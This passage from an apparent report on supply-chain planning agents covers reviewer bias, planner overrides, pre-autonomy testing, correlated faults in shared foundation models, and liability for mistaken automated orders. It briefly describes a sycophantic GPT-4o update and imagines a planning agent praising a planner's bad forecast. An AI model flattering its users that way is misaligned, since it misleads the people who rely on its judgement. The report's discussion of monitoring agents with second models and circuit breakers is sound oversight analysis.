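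Reviewers may also be biased by seeing the AI system's decision too early. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. For a small share of orders, a company could have planners enter their own quantity before seeing the system's. It could also repeat Anthropic's experiment by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and blocking them in the ERP system so that none can reach a supplier. It would then know how many errors its own reviewers catch.

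### When planners' changes help

Planners can also interfere too much. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a trial at an American car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing slow-selling products from its stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The 12-month trial covered more than 30,000 products, and the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly chosen stores.

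The buyers' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall because most of the products were mature or declining, but increased it by more than 23% for new products. The researchers think the buyers did well with new parts because they talked to suppliers. Car dealers handle repairs under warranty, so suppliers learn how a new part is selling before the retailer has any sales data.

The stores were chosen at random, so this is strong evidence about one retailer. But the software only recommended removing products, so every override kept a product on the shelf. The buyers may have been reluctant to drop products they had chosen, which would not necessarily make them bad at deciding how much to order.

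A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which still determined what to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation.

In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues divide 17,476 products into ten groups by profit margin. The two highest-margin groups accounted for 97% of the gain from the 24 merchants' changes to the forecasts, while changes to some low-margin groups lost money. Yet among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of low-margin ones and 82% of high-margin ones. On these estimates, leaving the lower-margin half of the products to the algorithm would have increased the gain by about a tenth and saved the merchants much of the work.

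The appendix also explains when a change makes a forecast more accurate. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, then

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η)

The second term is the noise a change adds. The last term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low. A change helps only if this benefit exceeds the added noise, so a planner who guesses makes the forecast worse on average. At the spare-parts chain, the changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130. Merchants cut the mean squared error for new products by 61% and made almost no difference for established ones.

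The two experiments suggest that people may do better when they correct an input and let software do the calculation, as Tesco's category managers did. The experiments involved different decisions, though, so the way the merchants intervened may not fully explain the results.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) compares 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer with actual sales. The manufacturers' planners changed 61–92% of forecasts, and the retailer's changed 8–14%. The table shows the average error of the changed forecasts as a percentage of actual sales.

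| Planners' change | Software's error | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upwards | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downwards | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upwards | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, downwards | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Downward changes made the forecasts more accurate, while upward changes made them less accurate. Percentage error exaggerates this difference, because a forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low. The median error is less sensitive to extreme cases. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced it slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the retailer's doubled it, from 21.2% to 43.2%. About half of the retailer's upward changes were in the wrong direction, which is no better than chance. Small upward changes were the worst, with only 36% in the right direction.

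*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and the paper found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias made the changed forecasts more accurate. A company could therefore keep its planners' changes but have software reduce the ones that tend to be too large.

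The supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days had useful information. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* also links their changes to the chance of selling more by keeping shelves better stocked, another factor the ordering system ignored. This evidence comes from the records of five stores, with no random assignment, so it is weaker than the evidence from the car-parts trial. But like the success with new car parts, it suggests that people add most when they know something that isn't in the data.

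An LLM agent that reads suppliers' emails might acquire some of this knowledge, though not what a buyer learns in informal conversation. Agents also make different mistakes from the software in these studies. A planner who is poor at improving sales forecasts may still be good at noticing that an agent has misread "boxes" as "pallets".

The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the software's recommendations, while Claude Code's users approved nearly every request. The buyers knew the products and had opinions about them, whereas a request from a coding agent mostly interrupts the user's work. Planners at the same company could make both mistakes, changing too many forecasts for products they care about and approving hundreds of routine orders without reading them.

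Oversight works better when reviewers can do more than approve or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's platform for building agents, which lets a company either ask a person for a simple confirmation or hand control back to the person, who can then change the details or add context. With the second option, a planner who knows about a road closure could change the delivery date instead of rejecting a sensible order.

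### A test before raising autonomy

Suppose a company wants to let its agent order washing powder and similar products without approval, which would be a move from level 2 to level 4. The company can start with a trial in which the agent receives live data and records the orders it would place, but has no access to the ERP system. The trial should last long enough to include a promotion, a public holiday and some late deliveries.

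If planners carefully check 3,000 of the agent's decisions and find no serious errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 0.1%. At 200,000 decisions a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 200 serious errors daily. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one late supplier can affect hundreds of orders, so the company should count the different situations it has tested as well as the orders.

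A trial in which the agent proposes orders but planners place their own can't show how the agent handles its own mistakes, because the next day's stock depends on the planners' orders. An agent that ignores stock already on order might seem to order only slightly too much each day, but in real use the excess would build up.

The company should therefore compare the agent with planners in real use, as the car-parts retailer did. It could let the agent order for a random selection of stores, under a low spending cap, while planners still approve orders for the rest. The cost of shortages, surplus stock and freight is a better measure than how often the agent and the planners agree, since the planners may be wrong. Including an order-up-to policy would also be useful, because it beat the LLM agents in normal weather in the typhoon experiment. In another group of stores, planners could correct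 the agent's forecasts before it orders.

Good average results aren't enough if a rare failure would be very expensive. A rough estimate of the cost of over-ordering is

worst-case cost = limit per order × orders per hour × hours until someone stops the agent × share of value lost

If an agent with a $500 limit per order places 200 unwanted orders an hour at that limit for 12 hours overnight, and the company loses 20% of their value, the mistake costs $240,000. One such night every two years would average about $330 a day. An agent that saves four hours of planners' time a day at $50 an hour saves only $200, so it would not be worth the risk. Capping each night's orders at $50,000 reduces the worst-case loss to $10,000, or about $14 a day, which makes the agent worthwhile. These estimates hold only if the ERP system enforces both limits. The company needs a separate estimate for orders that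 are too small, because this formula doesn't include lost sales.

The company can only guess the number of hours until it rehearses stopping the agent. On a normal working day, with the usual alerts and staff, a manager can feed the agent a false stock record in a test version of the system and time how long someone takes to notice and stop the agent. If that takes 20 hours instead of 12, the worst case without the nightly cap rises to $400,000. The rehearsal should also show whether the night shift has the authority to stop the agent, whether any orders still go out afterwards, and whether the replacement ordering rule works.

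Planners should also spend part of the rehearsal ordering by hand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee agents can gradually lose the skills and knowledge that oversight requires. The company should repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the LLM or the company rewrites the agent's instructions, since even a small change in wording raised some agents' costs in the Beer Game.

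## What happens when many companies share one faulty model

A vendor can change an agent's software overnight for every customer, including companies that have tested the agent for months, capped its orders and rehearsed stopping it. If the change makes the agent worse, hundreds of companies may start making the same mistake at once, and suppliers that serve many of them will receive all the wrong orders at the same time.

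### Outages and model faults

A model fault is an error in a model, its instructions or its configuration that causes wrong decisions while the service keeps running, whereas an outage stops the software from making decisions.

If the washing powder company's platform goes down, no orders appear and someone will probably notice the same day. Earlier orders keep arriving for five days, so a planner has time to order by hand. If the platform instead forecasts 5% too much for every product, the orders go out on time and look normal. In the earlier example, a company with 20,000 products bought $2 million of stock it didn't need, and no single order was large enough to reach a planner. If 100 companies of that size used the same platform, together they would buy $200 million of stock they didn't need.

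The best-known faulty release of recent years caused something closer to an outage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a new file of rules for detecting attacks. The file didn't match the program that read it, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers crashed, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

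A planning vendor could make a similar mistake, since it also sends updates to many customers at once. A crashed computer is obvious, but a faulty planning model could run for weeks before anyone noticed. Withdrawing the model would stop new errors but wouldn't cancel the orders suppliers already had. A company can usually sell extra washing powder later, though, while an airline can't sell seats on a flight it has cancelled.

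The pricing failure that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe is a closer match. In December 2014 RepricerExpress, a tool that many small sellers used to set their Amazon prices, cut thousands of products to £0.01 for about an hour. The tool was still running and shoppers could still buy, so the sellers lost money on every sale. They noticed quickly because a one-penny price is obviously wrong, but they might not have noticed a 4% cut for months.

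Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in detail how long subtle faults can last. It covers three changes made in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Change | Purpose | Effect | Days until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | Lower cost | A bug deleted it at every later step, so the agent became forgetful | 15 |
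| An instruction to keep answers short | Less wordy output | Worse code | 4 |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March, but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in users' feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the pattern harder to see. A planner whose agent orders slightly too much may not find out until the warehouse is full, whereas programmers can often tell within minutes that code doesn't work.

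### Four routes to many customers

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that systems built by different organisations from the same components, such as data or models, tend to produce the same outcomes. Companies that use planning agents can share a foundation model, a vendor's instructions and code, a data feed or a default setting.

A faulty foundation model can affect the most companies, because rival vendors may build on the same one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for about 80% of the foundation model market. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A planning agent with this fault might tell a planner that a bad forecast of next month's sales was good. Providers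 also retire old models, and every vendor using a retired model then has to move its agents to another one at about the same time, often with instructions written for the old model.

Faults in a vendor's own instructions or code affect only that vendor's customers. The Claude Code faults, for example, didn't affect the interface through which other companies use Claude, so a planning vendor that had built its own agent on the same models would not have had them. A company therefore can't judge its exposure just by asking which foundation model its vendor uses.

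A shared data feed can carry an error to customers of several vendors. Suppose a port information service reports a likely closure of 30 days when the right figure is 3. The formula from the typhoon experiment would then give a buffer of 0.5 × 30 × 4 = 60 units instead of 6, whichever LLM or optimiser did the calculation. Changing vendors wouldn't help if the new vendor bought the same feed. Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depend on the same data sources.

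A default setting affects every customer that hasn't changed it. Suppose a vendor raises its default safety stock to cover 99% of lead times instead of 95%. For washing powder, the multiple of the standard deviation rises from 1.645 to 2.326, and the safety stock from 150 boxes to 212. At $4 a box, a company with 20,000 similar products would buy about $5 million of extra stock. This might suit a company that sells medicines but be a costly mistake for one that sells garden furniture. Many customers would probably keep the new default. Most Claude Code users did when Anthropic reduced the tool's default reasoning, even though Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting clearer.

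### Which models the platforms use

The vendors differ in how much they depend on one foundation model.

| Platform | Foundation models | What a fault in one model could affect |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Claude for most reasoning, SAP's own model for data in tables, and Mistral and Cohere for customers that need local control | Much of the reasoning by SAP's agents |
| Blue Yonder | General-purpose models it doesn't name, plus its own smaller models built from NVIDIA's Nemotron | For its own models, one type of task at every customer that uses the model |
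| Kinaxis | A choice of models for agents that customers build, including GPT and Gemini | Customers that chose the faulty model |
| Oracle | Several, with no preferred AI company | The agents that use the faulty model |

Forrester describes Claude as SAP's primary reasoning model and groups Oracle with vendors that are neutral between models. The trade publication Techzine calls Claude "one of the foundation models" for SAP's agents. That is compatible with Forrester's account but makes SAP sound less dependent on Claude. Kinaxis names GPT and Gemini only as examples, so its customers may have other choices.

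At o9, the choice of LLM should matter less, because conventional software does most of the processing in its 10-80-10 design. A faulty LLM could still misread many customers' questions in the same way. A fault in the shared optimiser, which is not an LLM, could be just as serious.

Forrester warns that SAP's reliance on Claude creates a concentration risk, which it expects to concern boards in regulated industries within two years. It notes that SAP's plan depends on a stable partnership with Anthropic, and that 21% of cloud software decision-makers at large companies name vendor lock-in as a top commercial concern. It advises companies to commit to a general design, pilot individual products and set criteria for going ahead before they make SAP the basis of their AI strategy for 2030.

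This warning is mainly about business dependence, such as higher prices or the end of a partnership. Relying on one model also increases the damage a fault could do, but the two risks need different remedies. For example, a contract guaranteeing five years of access to Claude would protect SAP's customers from the end of the partnership, but not from a bad update.

Blue Yonder is reducing its dependence on outside providers. In May 2026 it announced the system behind its specialised warehouse models. It trains these models on synthetic data and expected customers to begin using them later that year. Mills quotes its chief executive, Duncan Angove, as calling this "owned intelligence, not rented intelligence". Owning the models means that no AI company can change or retire them without Blue Yonder's agreement. But they may inherit flaws from Nemotron, and a training mistake could reach every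 customer that uses them.

Vendors also share computing infrastructure. Blue Yonder's newer products run on Snowflake's data platform and Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *Blueprint for the AI supply chain* (2025). A problem with that infrastructure would usually cause an outage, which is easier to notice and plan for than a faulty model.

### How correlation changes the total loss

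Suppose a vendor has *n* customers and each one's annual loss from agent errors has a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between any two customers' losses is ρ, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

Var(total) = *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²

The standard deviation of the total is therefore

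σ√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

| Correlation | 100 customers | 3,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10σ | 55σ |
| 0.01 | 14σ | 305σ |
| 0.1 | 33σ | 950σ |
| 0.5 | 71σ | 2,122σ |
| 1 | 100σ | 3,000σ |

When losses are independent, some customers' good years offset others' bad years, so the total varies much less than the individual losses would suggest. Correlation weakens this protection, and the effect grows with the number of customers. Blue Yonder has more than 3,000, though many may not use its agents. Across 3,000 customers, a correlation of only 0.01 would make the total more than five times as variable as it would be with independent losses.

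Sharing a model makes companies' losses more likely to fall in the same year, but it doesn't change the average loss. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs $1 million. The average total is $1 million a year whether or not they share a model. If their faults are independent, five or more companies will have one in the same year only about once every 300 years. If they share one model and it fails for all of them at once, they will lose $100 million in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the other 99. Records from the years without losses wouldn't reveal this risk, so a correlation estimated from past losses could be far too low.

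An individual company may not care, because its own risk is 1% either way, but the difference matters to an insurer that covers all 100 companies and to their suppliers. If a manufacturer sells to 100 retailers that each order an average of 100 boxes a day, with a standard deviation of 14, its total orders average 10,000 boxes a day. The standard deviation of that total is 140 boxes, or 1.4%, if the retailers' orders vary independently, and about 1,000 boxes, or 10%, if the correlation between them is 0.5. The bullwhip effect can then enlarge these swings before they reach the factory.

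Financial researchers have studied the same problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when many agents share a foundation model, their joint behaviour matters more than the failure of any one agent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that errors can build up over time if the agents' actions change something they all depend on. In a supply chain, they might all depend on one supplier's stock. If 100 agents over-order and empty the warehouse, they will all face longer delivery times the following week and may order even more.

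### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several LLMs would reduce the correlation between companies' errors if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

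Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for other differences such as accuracy. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, but if this pattern has continued, a company that picks the two best LLMs of late 2026 will get less variety than it might expect.

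Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even closer relationship in forecasting. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1–0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical random error by

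√((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

Averaging the three LLMs, which have a correlation of 0.77, reduces the error by only 8%, compared with 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors, though. He subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. If two models answered "50%" to every question, their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1, even if the models had nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Two models may agree more often than they would by chance because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so the measured similarity depends on what the researcher counts as independence. On a multiple-choice test, models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the others.

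These figures are not estimates of ρ for planning customers, because the tested models answered the same questions, while a car manufacturer and a grocer give their agents different data and ask for different decisions. The results are more useful for judging whether a second LLM would catch the first one's mistakes on the same order.

### When the shared model works properly

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model has no fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two companies can make worse decisions overall by using the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each company's own judgement. The paper models two firms hiring staff, but the argument also fits two retailers that need new suppliers after a factory fire.

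Suppose three suppliers each have room for one new customer, and one of them is unreliable. Each retailer can rank the suppliers with shared software or have its own buyer rank them. The retailers then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked supplier that still has room.

| Place of the unreliable supplier | Shared software | A retailer's own buyer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% |
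| Second | 40% | 30% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

A single retailer is better off using the software, because it is half as likely as the retailer to rank the unreliable supplier first. But if both retailers use it, they take the top two suppliers from the same list, and there is a 50% chance that one of them gets the unreliable supplier.

If both rely on their buyers, who make independent mistakes, the chance is slightly lower. The retailer that chooses first picks the unreliable supplier 20% of the time. Otherwise one good supplier has gone, and the other buyer prefers the unreliable supplier to the remaining good one 35% of the time, assuming the two good suppliers are equally likely to appear in either order. The total is

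0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.48

The best arrangement is for one retailer to use the software and the other to use its buyer, which reduces the chance to about 43%. But if both use the software, neither has a reason to switch to its buyer, because switching alone would raise its own chance of getting the unreliable supplier from 25% to nearly 26%.

The two retailers in this example lose only about 5% compared with the best arrangement, and there is a limit to how large such a loss can be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value is at least half of the best possible.

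The proof requires, roughly, that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two options correctly than incorrectly. A model fault could break this condition. For example, an update might make the software favour low prices so strongly that it usually ranks the unreliable supplier first. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if rankings can violate the condition without restriction. Their reassuring result therefore applies to normal operation, not to a serious fault.

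Agents may also compete for the same remedy. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that LLMs' choices are much more alike than people's when neither has an incentive to coordinate. In the earlier port example, rerouting for $22,000 was worthwhile because the expected loss from a closure was $30,000. If 100 companies' agents reach that conclusion within an hour and all try to book the same second port, the price may rise above $30,000, making rerouting no longer worthwhile. The agents in the typhoon experiment had a similar problem when companies at several stages stocked up in response to the same warning.

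### The case for sharing a model

A shared fault doesn't affect every customer equally. A bug in how a model handles public holidays matters only to companies with a holiday coming up. If a model forecasts 5% too much, the extra orders go out automatically at level 4 but reach a planner first at level 2. If a company's agent only answers questions, the extra orders may never be created. Most of the autonomy on sale in 2026 was at level 1 or 2, so a fault in an LLM would probably have caused few orders to go out automatically. The risk will grow as customers raise their limits.

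These differences help less when customers resemble each other. Two grocers in the same country sell many of the same products, observe the same holidays and may have kept the same default settings. They also buy from the same manufacturers, which would receive both companies' wrong orders.

A better argument for sharing is that a vendor can find a fault once and fix it for everyone. If 100 companies each built their own agent, each would have to find its own bugs. Suppose each company had a 3% chance per year of a $1 million fault with its own agent and a 1% chance with a shared one. Separate agents would cost the group an average of $3 million a year, and the shared agent would cost it $1 million. Every company would be better off with the shared agent, despite the 1% chance each year that the fault would hit all 100 at once. A supplier to these companies that couldn't survive such a year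 might still prefer that they use separate agents.

Companies shared faults before LLMs too, since thousands of them could use the same forecasting program or ordering formula. Using an LLM adds another company, the model provider, which can change the model without the planning vendor's involvement. Faults are also harder to find in an LLM because its answers vary even when nothing is wrong.

### Staged releases and pinned versions

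In a staged release, the vendor gives an update to a few customers before everyone else. If a fault costs each affected customer $10,000 a day and the vendor takes five days to find it, customers lose $150 million when the update goes to all 3,000 of them at once, compared with $1.5 million when it goes to 30 first.

However, the vendor may need longer to find the fault with only 30 customers. Suppose each customer's weekly inventory costs normally vary by 10%, independently of other customers' costs. The standard error of the average is then

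10% ÷ √(customers × weeks)

A fault that raises costs by 10% would stand out in the first week (at two standard errors). A fault that raises them by 1% would take about 13 weeks to detect with 30 customers, but no more than a week with 3,000. Staged releases are therefore much better at catching large faults than small ones. Each stage should also last longer than a typical lead time, because an order placed today may not cause a shortage or a surplus until the goods are due.

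Testing before release is useful but can't replace this. Blue Yonder says each of its models must meet strict criteria before deployment. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short and found no problem. It found a 3% drop in performance on one test only after the release, when it ran a broader set. Anthropic has since promised to run broader tests on every change to Claude Code's main instructions, and to use gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make the agent less intelligent.

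Version pinning lets a customer stay on one version of the model until it has tested the next. A retailer could avoid updates in November and December, when a fault would be most expensive. Pinning also works as an informal staged release if customers update at different times rather than all waiting for others to go first.

The pin has to cover everything that can change the agent's decisions. Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind, but that setting covered only the program, not the file of rules, so the faulty file still reached them. A planning customer would need to pin the foundation model, the instructions, the agent's code and the default settings. It can't usefully pin live data such as port closures, so it needs separate checks for those, such as a limit on how far a lead time can change in a day. Pinning also delays improvements and security fixes,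 keeps any existing fault in place, and ends when the provider retires the model.

### A second model and vendor-wide monitoring

According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications have a backup model from another provider ready to take over. This is a good defence against an outage but does little about a model fault, because the main model still returns output and nothing triggers the switch.

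To catch a fault, the second model has to check the first one's decisions while both are running. Kim and colleagues' results suggest it will miss many mistakes that LLMs tend to share, such as ordering too close to average demand. It should be better at catching a fault introduced by one provider's latest update, because the other provider's model won't have received that update. The vendor can then look for a sudden rise in disagreements between the models, even if it doesn't know which one is right. But if both models use the same wrong stock record, their decisions may not differ at all.

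Conventional software can be a cheaper check. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of 21 investment agents, recommends using several foundation models together with optimisers that don't depend on an LLM, because apparent variety can otherwise turn into "a single hidden bet". In planning, the software could compare every order the agent places with the quantity given by the order-up-to formula. If the formula gives 150 boxes and the agent orders 300, a planner should check why. The vendor should investigate an update if the average gap between the agent and the formula grows from 2% to 7% on the day of the update.

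A vendor can find this kind of pattern much more easily than any customer can. One retailer whose orders rise by 5% may blame the weather. The vendor can compare customers that have the update with similar ones that don't, and the weather should affect both groups about equally. It could also keep a small group on the old version for several months after the general release, to help it find faults too subtle to detect in the early stages. Customers may not want to share their orders with a vendor that also serves their competitors, but the vendor needs only a few summary figures, such as each customer's average gap from the formula.

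Trout and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that would slow down or isolate large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. For planning agents, this would turn a model fault into an outage, which is usually better if each customer has a fallback. But a false alarm would stop thousands of healthy agents.

The vendor also has to consider the effects of the repair. Once the agent is correct, 100 retailers with too much stock on order may all order nothing on the same day, and the manufacturer's daily orders would fall from a record high to none. The vendor could warn suppliers about the fault and let customers reduce their orders over a week or two, which would cost the retailers a little more in storage but give the factory steadier work.

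## Who bears the loss from an agent's decision

If nobody cancels a mistaken order in time, someone has to pay for the goods. Suppose a supermarket chain buys 100,000 punnets of strawberries a week at $2 each. Its agent mistakes a monthly forecast for a weekly one and orders 400,000, and the supplier's software confirms the order within a minute. Nobody at either company notices before the trucks arrive, and the chain throws away the extra 300,000 punnets.

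| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra strawberries | $600,000 |
| Disposal | $30,000 |
| Profit lost because the strawberries filled space meant for other fruit | $120,000 |
| Total | $750,000 |

The chain could try to avoid paying the supplier or claim the money from the vendor of its planning platform. The vendor could then try to recover its losses from the maker of the foundation model.

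### Is the buyer bound by the order?

The chain probably has to honour the order. The main US law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states to adopt. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. New York has its own law on electronic records, and the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by software.

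Section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) allows two companies' "electronic agents", whether simple ordering programs or LLMs, to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A buyer therefore can't escape the contract just because no employee approved the order. The supplier still needs an offer and an acceptance, but the order and the confirmation would normally be enough.

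Section 10, on errors, gives the chain little help. It lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with a company's software, such as typing 400 instead of 40, if the software offered no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly. It also covers some transmission errors, but the supplier received exactly what the chain's agent sent. The chain would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Broadly, a US court may release a buyer from a contract based on a serious mistake if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, unless the buyer had accepted the risk.

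UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system to take it, unless the two companies have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result doesn't change this.

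Article 8 contains an exception for unexpected actions, which countries can leave out. The supplier can't rely on the order if two conditions are both true:

- the chain could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it.

The supplier might dispute the first condition if the agent had previously confused months with weeks. UNCITRAL's guide treats information about a system's design and operation as relevant, so a vendor's warning about this kind of error could weaken the chain's case. The second condition depends on how strange the order looks. A supplier that has sold the chain 100,000 punnets a week for years should probably question an order for 400,000, unless a big promotion or a holiday could explain it. An order for 110,000 would not look strange. Article 8 is therefore most useful for absurd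 orders, which are also the easiest for software to block.

A deal between two programs can be hard to undo. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. The majority decided whether the winning side had known of a mistake by looking at what the programmer of its software knew, and found that he had not known of one. On that approach, a supplier whose software confirms every order automatically may be in a stronger position than one whose sales manager reads the order and keeps quiet.

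The chain can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with its supplier that a named person must confirm any order over twice the usual size. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

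A chain that is bound by an order doesn't always have to pay the full price. If it notices the error before delivery and refuses the extra fruit, the supplier can usually resell the fruit and claim the difference between the contract price and the resale price. If the fruit resells for $1.20 a punnet, the chain owes 300,000 × $0.80 = $240,000 plus the supplier's expenses. That is much less than $750,000, so calling the supplier promptly may save the chain more than any later lawsuit.

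### What the vendor owes its customer

If the chain instead has to bear the whole $750,000 and wants the vendor to pay, its rights depend mostly on its contract. The table compares SAP's *Master Cloud Customer Agreement* (2025), a sample contract for US customers, with two Oracle documents. Oracle (2023) is the Bahamas edition of the company's general cloud agreement, and Oracle (2025) sets out its terms for AI. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

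| Term | SAP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | One year's fees for the affected service | Fees for the affected service in the 12 months before the event |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits, work stoppages | Indirect losses, lost revenue, profits, sales and data |
| Remedy for a service that breaches the warranty | Correction or, failing that, termination | Correction or, failing that, termination |
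| AI output | May be incorrect; the customer relies on it at its own discretion | Provided "as is", with all liability disclaimed as far as the law allows |
| Who must check AI output | The customer | The customer |

Suppose the chain pays $250,000 a year for its planning service. Under SAP's terms, it can't claim the $120,000 in lost profit, which leaves $630,000. The cap then limits the claim to $250,000, so the chain bears at least $500,000 of the loss. Fees for other SAP products don't raise the cap, and a second bad order in the same contract year would fall under the same $250,000 limit.

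The chain probably wouldn't recover even the $250,000. SAP warrants that its service will work materially as its documentation describes, and that SAP will provide it with reasonable skill and care. One wrong order doesn't prove a breach of either promise. If there is a breach, the customer's only remedy under the warranty is to have SAP fix the service or, if SAP fails, to cancel the subscription. A chain that canceled with six months of prepaid service remaining would get back $125,000 for the service it would no longer receive. To be compensated for the strawberries, it would need another legal basis for its claim.

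Oracle's AI terms are stricter than its general agreement and take priority over it. If the wrong order counts as AI output, Oracle may owe nothing, regardless of the cap. The chain could argue that the fault lay in conventional software, such as the program that stored the forecast, in which case the general agreement would apply. This could be hard to prove when an LLM and an optimiser both contributed to the order. Oracle also requires customers to defend it against claims arising from a dispute with another company over the customer's use of its AI. If the strawberry supplier sued Oracle, the chain might have to pay for Oracle's defence.

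The duty to check output fits poorly with how vendors advertise agents. Oracle promotes agents that can "make decisions, and take action", but its AI terms require customers to verify output independently before using it. SAP's AI terms (2024) require customers to assess output before relying on it, and list human review among the methods. At level 4, human review comes too late to meet these requirements because the agent places the order before any planner sees it.

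A customer might satisfy SAP's requirement with automatic checks, since the listed methods include software scans. But SAP's warranties don't apply if the customer has used the service in breach of the agreement, so SAP could argue that a customer with no checks on its agent's orders had lost even its right to a correction. Under the sample contract, customers also agree that they are not relying on SAP's advertising or public comments about future features, so a slogan about the autonomous enterprise would be weak support for a claim.

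Other vendors use similar wording. Blue Yonder's *Trading Partner Network Member Terms* (2024) cover its network for trading partners, not its planning software. Under these terms, Blue Yonder provides AI services "as-is" and tells customers to "exercise caution before automating any critical workflows". o9 Solutions' *Terms of Use*, which apply only to trials that customers don't use for real business, cap liability at 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits and the cost of buying substitute goods.

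These terms are partly reasonable. The vendor doesn't know how many strawberries the chain can sell, and the chain chooses the agent's spending limit. A vendor that earned $250,000 a year from each customer could not cover unlimited losses without charging much more. But the same terms protect the vendor when it is at fault, for example when it releases a bad update that the customer had no way to detect.

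### Can the vendor recover from the model maker?

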